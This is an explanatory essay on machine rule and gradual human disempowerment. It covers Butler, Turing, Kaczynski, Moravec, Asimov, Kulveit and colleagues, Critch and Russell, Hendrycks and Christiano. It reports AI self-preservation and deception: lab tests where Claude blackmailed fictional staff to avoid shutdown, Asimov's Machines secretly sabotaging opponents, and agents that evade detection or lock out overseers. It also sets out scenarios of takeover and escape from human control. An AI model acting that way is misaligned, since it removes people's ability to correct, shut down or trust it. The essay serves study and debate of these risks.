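# Rule by intelligent machines: early benefits and the long-run risk to human survival

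## What it would mean for machines to rule

Machine rule means that machines make most of the decisions that shape a society, whether or not people still hold the formal offices. A parliament could still sit and a president could still sign laws, as long as machines decided the content of the laws, budgets and court rulings. The English writer Samuel Butler described the idea in 1863, before computers existed. Some people expect such a society to be richer, safer and better governed than any before it, while others expect the people in it to end up powerless or extinct. Many writers expect both, with the benefits coming first.

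### Four degrees of machine decision-making

"Machines make the decisions" can describe very different arrangements. A hospital, for example, must divide a fixed sum for the year among wards, staff and equipment. In the arrangement where the machine has the least power, it advises. The finance director asks an AI system how many patients to expect in winter, reads the forecast and writes the budget herself. If she thinks the forecast is wrong, she ignores it.

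At the next level of control, the machine proposes and a person approves. The system drafts every line of the budget, which takes effect only when the director signs it. She can veto the draft, but she starts from the machine's version, and she would have to redo the work to find out whether another way of dividing the money would have been better.

Next, the machine decides and a person may review the decision afterward. The system moves money between wards every night as patients come and go. In the morning the director can open the record and reverse any transfer, but by then the money has moved, and nobody checks the transfers if she is busy.

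At the highest degree, no person is involved in the decisions. The system sets the budget, buys from suppliers whose own systems set the prices, and hires and dismisses staff. No one is responsible for checking it, and after some years there may be no one on the staff who knows how.

The degree of machine rule on paper can differ from the degree in practice. If a hospital director signs four hundred budget lines in ten minutes and has never sent one back, she has the right of approval, but the machine in effect decides. The degree in practice depends on whether somebody has the time, knowledge and authority to decide otherwise, and whether the hospital could carry on if she did. A count of the laws that require a human signature would therefore be a poor measure of machine rule. The degree also affects how hard it is to go back. A hospital that only takes advice from an AI system can drop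 it tomorrow, but one that has run for ten years without human planners would first have to find and train some while keeping its wards open.

### Takeover, handover and disempowerment

Machines could come to rule by takeover or by handover. In a takeover, machines seize power against the will of the people who built or used them. For example, the hospital's system locks the director out of the accounts and blocks her attempts to shut it down. In a handover, people transfer decisions to machines through many separate choices, as when the board lets the system settle one more kind of spending each year because the last year went well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, treats sudden seizure as the conventional picture of AI catastrophe and gradual loss of control as a recent addition. That may be true of the research literature, but the older texts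 mostly describe handover. The two can also combine, since machines could more easily seize power in a society that had already given most of it away.

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence what happens to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that handover alone could disempower humanity for good, and distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Wages might fall to almost nothing as a share of the economy while people live comfortably on dividends, state payments or a universal basic income, and the usual statistics would show a boom. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. This could happen inside a rich economy if AI-run businesses outbid people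 for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The second part of this definition is contentious because it can include a world where people are healthy and well fed but have permanently lost the power to direct their own future. Kulveit and colleagues count such a world as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about people's day-to-day lives could reasonably refuse to class it with extinction.

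Lock-in, which is also defined by permanence, is a condition in which the people living under an arrangement can no longer change it. A constitution that takes a two-thirds majority to amend is hard to change, but the people under it are not locked in. Even a good arrangement can be locked in, and machines need not be in charge, since a few people with obedient machines might be able to lock one in.

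An aligned AI reliably does what the people it serves want, whoever those people are. A budget system aligned with a hospital's owners might close the maternity ward even if every patient in town objected. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, for how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. In their view, economies and states have served people largely because they could not function without human work and thought. This tendency to serve the people they depend on is the implicit alignment of institutions. A version of the idea appears in the oldest text on machine rule.

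### From Butler to Joy

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Butler, who was then living in the back country of the same province. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years before, and Butler applied its reasoning to machines, partly in jest. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, far faster than any animal had changed, and that usefulness to people had shaped them as natural selection shapes living things. He also argued that people were creating their own successors by steadily giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which would one day be to machines what intellect is to humans.

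Butler thought people would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to people, and would probably be better off under "the beneficent rule of the machines" than in their present wild state. Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them, so they would treat people kindly, as farmers look after their animals. Although Butler joked about steam engines courting, he made a serious claim that this good treatment would last only as long as machines needed people. He saw that the need would end once machines could build machines without help, and he even thought people had an interest in bringing that day closer. His letter closes by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and says that if this is no longer possible, the servitude has already begun.

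Butler expanded the idea of his 1863 letter into "The Book of the Machines", a treatise within *Erewhon* (1872), his satirical novel set in an imaginary country. In the preface to a later edition, he recalled that he wrote the letter before any other part of the novel.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, cited *Erewhon* in a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He spent most of the talk on how to educate a machine. A schoolmaster would train a simple machine with signals that stand for pleasure and pain, and the machine would keep an index of which choices had turned out well. In the last paragraph, he supposed that the project succeeds and asked what would follow. He thought intellectuals would fear for their jobs but would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up. The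 machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that we should then expect them to take control at some stage, as in the novel.

He said little else on the subject. He did not explain whether the machines would seize control or be given it, or what they would do with it, and scholars still disagree about how much he was joking. In another broadcast that year, he said that machines might be kept subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that people would still feel greatly humbled.

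The best-known later version of the idea, in which the off switch fails, comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted a passage by him in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a largely hopeful book, and named the author only on the next page. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage there and reprinted it in his April 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. But Joy saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it.

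Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, so no human work is necessary. Either the machines then make all their own decisions, or people keep control over them.

Kaczynski considers a scenario in which machines make all the decisions. He thinks people would drift into it without choosing to, and without the machines having to seize power. As society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently. By then the machines are in effective control, and people depend on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski declines to guess what the machines would do next. His scenario leaves people at the machines' mercy, but he does not claim that they would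 die.

If people instead keep control, ordinary people might run their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. Elites do so already, Kaczynski says, but this one would have better techniques for managing everybody else and no use for their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, and a humane one might push down the birth rate until they died out. A soft-hearted elite would keep people fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, and would engineer away their wish for power. Such people might be happy, he writes, but they would not be free; they would have the status of domestic animals. Butler uses the same image but reaches the opposite verdict. Elite control is also the only scenario in the passage in which humanity dies out. Because people would decide on this and the machines would do exactly as their owners asked, aligned AI would not prevent it if the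 wrong people controlled the AI.

Kaczynski does not defend several of his assumptions. His first branch assumes that people lose the ability to make the decisions, not just the habit, and that nobody keeps a working alternative. A hospital that made its staff plan by hand for one month a year could more easily stop relying on machines. He also assumes that machines will be better than people at everything. If some important work still needed people, they would keep some bargaining power.

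Joy found support for the passage in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected that in a completely free market robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Moravec allowed that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in style, perhaps for a long while. Joy also asked Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines, about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots. Hillis, who seemed at peace with the idea, answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. In Kaczynski's account of drift, people lose the choice by getting used to such changes.

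### The question in late 2026

Butler, Turing and Kaczynski had to imagine capable machines. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. It was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but do not yet know what it is. The nonprofit METR rates AI systems by how long their tasks would take a person, a measure that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated in November. The best models now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and this length doubles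 roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). AI also speeds up its own development. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did up to October 2025, and attributes some 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). OpenAI's own measurements, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), show that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. AI systems are still weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*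 (2026).

Dividing a hospital's money is more like designing a good test than proving a theorem, because no computer can check the answer. Machines' weakness in judgment therefore matters for machine rule. For now it gives people a reason to keep making some decisions themselves, though better machines would remove that reason.

The claim under study is that rule by machines may begin well and end badly for the same reason. People will hold on to decisions, and to the staff who can make them, if machines decide badly. If machines decide well, each step from advice towards full control is justified, but it also leaves fewer people with the knowledge or bargaining power to take the decisions back. This can happen without any failure along the way. The hospital's patients live longer, its costs fall, and the board trusts the system because of its real record. But that record comes from years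 when people could still have replaced the system, so the board has no evidence of how the system, or whoever commands it, will treat people once they can no longer replace it.

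## The case that machine government would be good and would last

An optimist can answer the hospital board's worry directly. If the system behaves well because of the way its builders made it, and not because people could replace it, it should go on behaving well once they no longer can. Nobody can arrange this with a human ruler, who comes to office with needs and ambitions already in place. The strongest version of the case has five steps:

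1. Machines would govern more competently than people, because they can take in more facts and work out more of the consequences.
2. They would not crave power or take bribes. People inherit such appetites, while a machine need have only the motives that its makers give it.
3. Machines would produce enough for everybody to live well without working.
4. Makers can build good conduct into a machine so firmly that it behaves well even when nobody could punish it.
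5. People would therefore gain from machine rule, and would go on gaining, because none of these causes wears off with time.

The case combines arguments from several authors. In Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), a book of linked science fiction stories, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks a robot would make the best possible public official, because its built-in laws would make it incapable of tyranny, corruption, stupidity or prejudice. The economic and legal arguments come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy cited in support of Kaczynski's reasoning. Seven years before Joy's article, Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) described a robot society in which people lived very well.

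### Income without work

Moravec expected robots to match people's general abilities between 2030 and 2040. Earlier automation had eventually shortened working hours, which spread the work among more people. But he thought robots would displace so much labor that the working day would have to shrink to almost nothing.

People might instead make a living by serving and amusing one another while robots ran the farms and factories, but Moravec argued that the money for this would run out. Today a barber cuts factory workers' hair and spends what they pay him on factory goods, so the money circulates. Robots don't need haircuts, so once they have replaced the workers, the barber's money still goes to the factory when he buys something, but none comes back. Goods would become very cheap, partly because customers had so little to spend. In what Moravec called the ridiculous extreme, robots would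 fill warehouses with necessities that nobody could buy.

He went on to point out that the extreme case leaves out the owners. Shareholders would keep drawing dividends after the last worker had left, and would spend some of the money on barbers. The result would resemble a feudal town, where commoners lived by serving the gentry. His argument therefore shows that most people would come to depend on a few owners, not that all paid work would end. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay on work in a fully automated economy, argues that some jobs would survive even if AI did everything better. People would keep the tasks at which they lag machines least, the tasks for which customers prefer a person, and decisions that seem to need a human conscience. Such jobs might still pay very little, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January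 2026). If machines are thousands of times more productive than people, he argues, even a tiny cost of dealing with a human worker could outweigh the benefit.

Moravec expected the majority to use their votes against a hereditary class of owners. In the early 1980s James Albus, who headed automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec himself favored extending Social Security, the American public pension. The government would tax robot firms, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". Each step would be a modest change to an existing program. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing the retirement of the whole human race.

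To show that people could live well this way, he pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money paid for foreign workers to do what robots would do later. Citizens enjoyed free health care and schooling, undemanding government jobs and long lives. His other model was Switzerland, where generous welfare and Italian immigrant labor had spared the Swiss the worst jobs, and which had stayed peaceful even when its German and French speakers were bitterly divided during the First World War. He added that hunter-gatherers in a good climate could find several days' food in an afternoon, so idleness may suit people better than they suppose.

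These examples suggest that comfort without hard work does not ruin people, but he needed a broader claim. Most Swiss citizens do work, and the Gulf states' rulers, unlike the governments in his scheme, are not elected. Writers still dispute what oil states show about how secure citizens are when the state does not need their labor.

OpenAI, one of the companies that would have to pay for Moravec's scheme, recently proposed a version of it. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents early ideas for sharing the gains as superintelligence approaches. The Decoder reported that they include a public wealth fund, similar to Albus's trusts, that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), AI companies would provide part of the fund's starting money, and governments would tax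 automated labor. Fortune (2026) also lists higher taxes on capital gains and lower taxes on wages. In its paper, OpenAI also warns that the gains may be concentrated in a few firms like itself. The proposals are not binding, and OpenAI leaves the choice among them to the democratic process, so they depend on voters, as Moravec's pensions do.

Machine government might have a great deal of wealth to share. Amodei thinks economies could grow by 10–20% a year, which would double output every four to seven years. If a tax took a constant share of output, the pensions it funded would double just as often. In his earlier and more hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined a century of scientific and social progress in five to ten years, with cures for most diseases and stronger democratic institutions, though even there he thought fair sharing would take deliberate effort.

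The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the vision furthest in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and use its wealth wisely. Human effort would then have no practical use, and Bostrom asks what would give life meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that most earlier utopias still had scarcity and sickness but handled them better. *Deep Utopia* gives optimists a useful description of their goal, but it assumes the safe development and good government that they have to prove. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* calls it a fantasy that humans with unchanged bodies and desires would rule such a universe, because people would want to change themselves. Machine government could then last while the people it was meant to serve turned into something else.

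### Laws built into the machines

Moravec forecast that by about 2050 firms would operate without any human staff. He saw no need for a new kind of law to govern them. A corporation can already own property and sign contracts, but it has no right to life, and a court can fine, restrict or dissolve it even if there is no person to imprison.

He also wanted to control firms in advance, through their software. In his design, powerful reasoning modules would work out what a firm could do, and much simpler modules would rate each possible outcome as good or bad. Whoever wrote the ratings would decide the firm's character. Legislators could therefore require every firm to carry an elaborate version of Asimov's laws of robotics, perhaps all of corporate law plus human rights and antitrust rules, with weights to settle conflicts among them. Such a firm would have no desire to cheat, and would even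 be "happy to die" to stay within the law.

Moravec allowed for failures. Firms might find creative readings of their laws, so people would need time to tune the laws until they worked as intended. An accident or a malicious person might still produce a rogue firm with superhuman intelligence. He proposed "police" clauses that would make all lawful firms act together against such a firm by refusing it services or, if necessary, by using force. Antitrust clauses would split any firm that grew too large, so that no outlaw could outmatch the rest.

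The closest existing equivalent to Moravec's built-in law is the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. It sets out values and principles, with reasons and examples, and Amodei says it aims to give Claude a stable good character that can cope with situations nobody listed in advance. His target for 2026 was a model that almost never goes against the spirit of the document, but he does not assume success. In laboratory tests, Claude has deceived people and blackmailed fictional employees to avoid a shutdown. One version also recognized that it was being tested, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring. Anthropic therefore also tries to read a model's internal workings and monitors its models in use.

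Two of Amodei's observations count against Moravec's design. First, Moravec has engineers choose a machine's motives, but today's models pick up humanlike motives from the vast body of human writing they are trained on. Amodei thinks a model could even acquire a desire for power from fictional characters, which weakens the claim that machines lack our appetites. Second, he doubts that AI systems could keep one another in check. Companies train their systems in similar ways and may build them on a handful of base models, so the same fault could appear in many at once. Moravec's antitrust rules would guarantee many firms, but their systems could still share a design, and a police force with the same fault as an outlaw would do little to stop it.

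### Asimov's benevolent Machines

Machines could also obey their built-in laws and still leave people without control. Asimov described this in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. In 2052, four computers called the Machines plan the world economy, one for each region, and war, unemployment and hunger have ended. People still hold office, but the official in charge of the East, home to half of humanity, admits that his job is largely a sinecure. Like all of Asimov's robots, the Machines obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a person or to let one come to harm through inaction.

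Then small things go wrong. A steel company makes 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, fears that the Machines are failing, but no engineer can check them. People used each machine brain to help design a better one, and after ten rounds nobody could understand the result. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine about the steel, it replies that the matter admits of no explanation. Byerley then notices that several people behind the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit it, and plans to outlaw the group.

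Calvin tells him that the ban would fail and that nothing is wrong. The Machines know how far each executive tends to stray from their advice and correct for it beforehand, so disobedience changes nothing. They have also widened the First Law from protecting each person to protecting humanity. Since humanity would suffer badly if it lost the Machines, they protect themselves first, and arrange small failures that make their opponents lose their positions. The harm is slight, as when one man loses his iodine plant to a competitor and becomes an engineer there on lower pay. The Machines hide the reason because knowing it would hurt people's pride.

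Byerley finds this horrible, and Calvin replies that it may be wonderful. She argues that humanity never had a say in its future, because economic forces, climate and war decided it, and that the Machines now understand those forces. She has a point, because machine rule should be compared with the control people really have, and most people have very little. But the Machines' rule takes away people's ability to learn from a famine or a slump and change their policies, so it is a case of lock-in even if the Machines are right. Calvin accepts that they might be leading humanity toward a farming society or a caste system without telling anyone.

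Calvin admits that she is guessing, and Asimov provides no remedy if she is wrong. Byerley would have seen the same errors, refusal to explain and downfall of opponents if the Machines had been pursuing some other goal. Moravec's period of tuning would not help him either, since people can only correct a creative reading of the law if they notice it.

### The power of voters

In Moravec's account, people would also be protected by being the only ones who could vote, a power Asimov's characters have only in name. He saw no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote, and thought it would be one of the few advantages people had left. He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage, because engineers could build a robot to enjoy its role, much as evolution produced worker castes among insects. The main job of voters would be to make sure that the robot firms kept paying their pensions.

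Voters could fine or dissolve a disobedient firm, using force hired from other firms if necessary. The power of the vote therefore depends on firms obeying their built-in laws. If the firms stopped obeying, voters would have no one to enforce their decisions.

Moravec also described two pressures on voters without treating either as a threat to the scheme. Communities would compete for firms, and any that taxed too heavily would drive them away and lose the revenue. He thought this would teach people modest expectations, but did not consider how low competition could push the tax. Firms would also study their customers' minds in increasing detail and steer them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He presented this as salesmanship, but the same customers would vote on the firms' taxes and laws, and firms could presumably influence those votes too. He took more care over dangerous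 people. Firms could not sell them certain powers, and anyone who wanted to become a machine without limits would have to give up their vote and pension and leave Earth.

Amodei, who wants people to remain in charge, sees the weakness more clearly. He argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, and that the bargain may stop working once that need ends. To buy time, he proposes progressive taxes, philanthropy and companies continuing to pay staff whose work they no longer need. He hopes AI will later help restructure markets to work for everyone. He also worries that people could live "good" lives without freedom, with AI systems telling them what to do and say at every moment. He rates humanity's odds as good if it acts decisively and carefully, a much more conditional claim than the optimist's fifth step.

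### The need for customers

In Moravec's economy, the need for customers might keep firms well behaved even where laws and votes failed, but only as long as something else made the firms pay their taxes. Ordinary goods are too cheap to earn much profit, so firms must keep inventing things that people want in order to pay those taxes. Suppose the firms pay 100 in tax, people receive the 100 as pensions, and they spend it all on the firms' products. The firms then have their money back, but they have given away the products. Firms compete for customers because each would otherwise lose them to its rivals, but the firms as a group don't need customers at all. If they all stopped paying the tax, they would lose their customers and keep the goods. Moravec makes no separate provision for that case.

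The physicist Garrett Lisi relies far more heavily on the machines' need for customers, so his argument has the advantage of not requiring built-in kindness. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, he points out that society already lives with powerful entities that love no one. He calls corporations "sociopaths" but says they do much good because they have to sell things and mostly obey the law. He predicts that their boards, which like to delegate, will hand more and more decisions to computers until machines run the world. He expects the first superhuman machines to be expensive and use a great deal of electricity, so they will have to earn enough to cover their costs, and he thinks they will serve people better than people can.

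Lisi adds, however, that machines will have this motive "at least for a while". He does not say what would end it. In his account, the motive comes from the machines' running costs and people's ability to pay them, which suggests it would weaken if machines became cheap to run or could earn enough from one another. He gives the trading systems of investment banks as an example of machines already competing for money, and these do not need to please shoppers.

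Lisi also expects governments, not companies, to run the first superintelligent machines. He considers this much more dangerous because governments write their own laws and compete through taxation, deception and war. In his worst scenario, which he calls unlikely, a superintelligent head of state tortures those who failed to help bring it into existence. The danger may therefore arrive before the well-behaved companies exist, and the only safeguard Lisi offers is a half-joking suggestion that the machines may be good to people who work on AI.

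Moravec himself saw a limit to how long good conduct would last. He expected firms to move much of their research into space, where some divisions would outlive their parent companies. Far from customers and taxes, these divisions would redesign themselves without direction from voters, and their built-in laws would matter less and less. If so, even built-in good conduct must be maintained by people who still have some control over the machines. To protect Earth, he relied on the police clauses, which could be expanded into a planetary defense run by the firms that still obeyed.

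## The case that dependence on machines ends badly after a good start

Moravec's firms behave well as long as people can adjust their laws, tax them and break them up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have this power mostly because institutions need people, and that this need has protected people more than laws or elections have.

They argue that people can lose control even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks and none lies or seeks power, because the operators compete with one another and the institutions they run stop depending on people. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, therefore treats this loss of control as the problem that remains after engineers have aligned the machines and governments have prevented the worst misuse.

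The paper first appeared in January 2025. Later that year ICML, a large machine learning conference, accepted a version called *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A position paper argues for a view and need not report new results. This one relies on history, economic statistics and reasoning about incentives, and it makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
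2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
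5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift, the result could be permanent disempowerment, and so an existential catastrophe.

### Why the need for people matters more than votes

Explicit control means acting on an institution to change it, as when voters remove a mayor or shoppers stop buying a brand. Implicit alignment can arise without anyone trying to change the institution, as when a mine owner who wants healthy miners pays for a clinic, or a government that wants tax revenue builds schools and keeps the roads open.

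Explicit forms of control, such as voting and buying, also get much of their force from the need for human work. Most shoppers spend wages. A strike works because the employer loses money when workers stay away. An election binds the loser partly because officials, police and soldiers might refuse to work for a president who lost and would not leave. If human work were no longer needed, people could still cast the same votes and make the same purchases, but these would give them less control.

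David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, made the historical case in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. He thinks citizens have little direct control over any state, and almost none in a country like North Korea. He argues that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property proved to be the best way to achieve growth. Governments that educated and freed their citizens got richer economies and stronger armies.

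Kulveit and colleagues add that people overlook this protection because they have never seen a society without it. This explanation is fair, but it also means nobody can point to a large society that lost the protection and show what followed.

### What ties the economy to people

According to the paper, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labor receives about 60% of income. These figures overlap because they measure the same output, one by who buys it and the other by who earns the money from it. Together they show how much ordinary households influence the economy's direction. Firms make what households will buy, and households can buy it largely because firms pay them to work. Workers also influence the economy by refusing some jobs, since employers have to pay extra to fill those that most people find dangerous or shameful.

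Like Amodei, Duvenaud thinks the cost of dealing with human workers could outweigh the value of any work left for them. He points out that companies don't hire twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour, because they would be more trouble than they are worth, though hiring them is also illegal. He expects adults to end up in the same position, so that a hospital that let a human surgeon operate would look as reckless as one that let a child do it. This prospect may discourage investment in training. If training takes ten years to pay off, and a machine might be able to do the job within five, neither the student nor a lender has much reason to pay for it. The supply of skilled people could then shrink while there was still work for them.

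Competition is the main pressure towards dependence on machines. Suppose a trucking company buys an AI route planner that cuts its fuel bill by 8%. Nobody loses a job, the drivers get home earlier, and profits rise. Within a year its rivals have planners too, and prices fall until customers receive the whole saving. The company now earns no more than it did before, but it can't give up the planner because it would lose money at the new prices.

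Then a rival lets its system accept orders and set prices. Customers' purchasing systems take the first good quote, so the owner loses orders when his dispatchers take ten minutes to do what the rival's system does in a second. He likes his dispatchers and keeps them longer than he can afford, but eventually he replaces them, then the drivers and mechanics, and then the managers, whose meetings delay decisions the system could make overnight. By now his best customers are automated factories that build equipment for other automated factories, and village shops provide 2% of his trade. The system recommends dropping the shops. If he refuses, he will have to charge everybody else more to cover the loss, and a competitor will take his business. He could switch the system off, but nobody at the company would know how to dispatch trucks without it.

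The owner has been getting richer, and the system has never disobeyed him. At every step he made the right decision for his company, and he could have decided otherwise only if a rule had bound his competitors too.

Critch and Russell (2023) tell a similar story about a whole economy in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI. Companies adopt software that advises managers, then software that replaces them. Productivity soars, life improves in almost every country, and some of the people who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire. Companies that keep human staff on principle fall behind. Automated companies also prefer to deal with one another, because people slow deals down. Eventually companies in mining, construction, power, freight and robot manufacturing supply one another with everything they need, forming what Critch and Russell call a production web.

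Such a web could keep running without outside customers. In the story, auditors find few records that a person could follow, and board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everybody agrees that the companies are doing harm, people depend on them for basic needs, and the companies have made their facilities too secure to shut down. Critch and Russell compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms together wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. No single firm was mainly to blame, and people later reversed the damage.

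Unlike the trucking company, the production web requires the assumption that its companies pursue a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by copying human executives. These goals guide the software when nobody is directing it, but they also mean that the machines are not faithfully serving their owners. Kulveit and colleagues claim that the trouble would come even if the machines did serve their owners faithfully, so they have to explain why owners who still want things for themselves would let their companies stop supplying people.

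### Selection and bad measures

One explanation is that competition determines which machines spread. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection applies to anything that meets three conditions: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds multiply faster than others. AI agents could meet all three, because companies will use different agents, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that perform well.

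Hendrycks thinks the most successful agents will often be the less scrupulous ones. An agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", and will sometimes lose to it. He calls the winners selfish, meaning only that their behavior spreads them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. He also expects the people who check an agent's work to stop after months without finding an error, because checking costs money.

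The mathematics comes from the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and the number of copies each individual leaves, divided by the average number of copies. Even a small advantage adds up over generations. If one agent in a hundred bends the rules, and companies copy such agents 10% more often than the rest in each generation, they will make up about half of all agents after 48 generations. That would take four years with a new generation every month.

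By the same equation, selection benefits people if they reward the right trait. Breeders made dogs gentle by choosing which ones had puppies, and a large enough fine would make rule-bending agents a bad purchase. The direction of selection depends on whether buyers and regulators can tell a good agent from one that only seems good. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an agent spread.

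Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, had already explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) why people might fail to tell the difference. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time, such as reducing reported crimes, but badly for actually preventing crime, because a police force can also lower the figure by discouraging complaints. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so it widens the gap between what people can measure and what they want. In his scenario, companies would increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own more and more on paper, while their advisers persuaded them that they were using their wealth to change the world.

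In Christiano's account of "going out with a whimper", people fix such problems for a time by choosing better measures. Then society grows too complex for human reasoning, and people have to rely on machines that pursue some simple measure to fix the problems. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really are getting richer and the machines are good at making society look prosperous. A state that slows down also falls behind its rivals.

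He was describing what could happen if engineers fail to make machines that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues use the same mechanism without assuming that failure. A video company's perfectly obedient AI will keep people watching, because that is how the company earns money. Duvenaud gives clickbait as an existing example. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know they are making clickbait, but any maker who switches to long educational videos loses their audience. Giving every maker a faithful AI assistant would make the clickbait more effective.

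### Culture without human carriers

Until now, culture has needed people to invent it, remember it and pass it on. This has limited how harmful it can become, because a way of life that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as opposed to both violence and sex, though a crusade also contributed to their end. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes on the paper, calls this one of the paper's best points: cultures could only develop in directions that kept people alive and productive, and they will lose that constraint when AI replaces human labor.

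The limit may already have weakened. Duvenaud follows the economist Robin Hanson in arguing that a rich world with one global culture can keep harmful customs for a long time, because few groups die out and even fewer are replaced by neighbors with better customs.

AI adds new reasons to leave culture to machines. They can produce songs, stories and lessons for almost nothing, tailor them to each person, and keep lonely people company at any hour. People already argue over how chatbots describe controversial subjects, as they used to argue over Wikipedia, because the chatbot's version becomes the standard one. As machines communicate more with one another, an idea could arise, change and spread among them without passing through a human mind.

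In relative disempowerment, people would have better entertainment and teaching than ever, and perhaps more company, but little influence on which ideas took hold. In absolute disempowerment, ideas that harm people could spread because the harm would no longer slow them down. Duvenaud imagines a public that comes to see any preference for humans over machines as prejudice, until arguing for such a preference is practically illegal.

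The argument about culture is the least developed part of the theory. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, called it perhaps the most original part and the hardest to understand. The paper can show that an old constraint on culture would weaken, but not how culture would then change. AI systems learn from human writing, so their culture would at least begin with human concerns and might keep them for a long time.

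### The state without taxpayers or soldiers

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, which gives them some power over it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. And if a general announces on the radio that he is the new president, Duvenaud says, people can phone soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. With a robot army, whoever had the administrator's password would be in control, and nobody outside could find out who that was.

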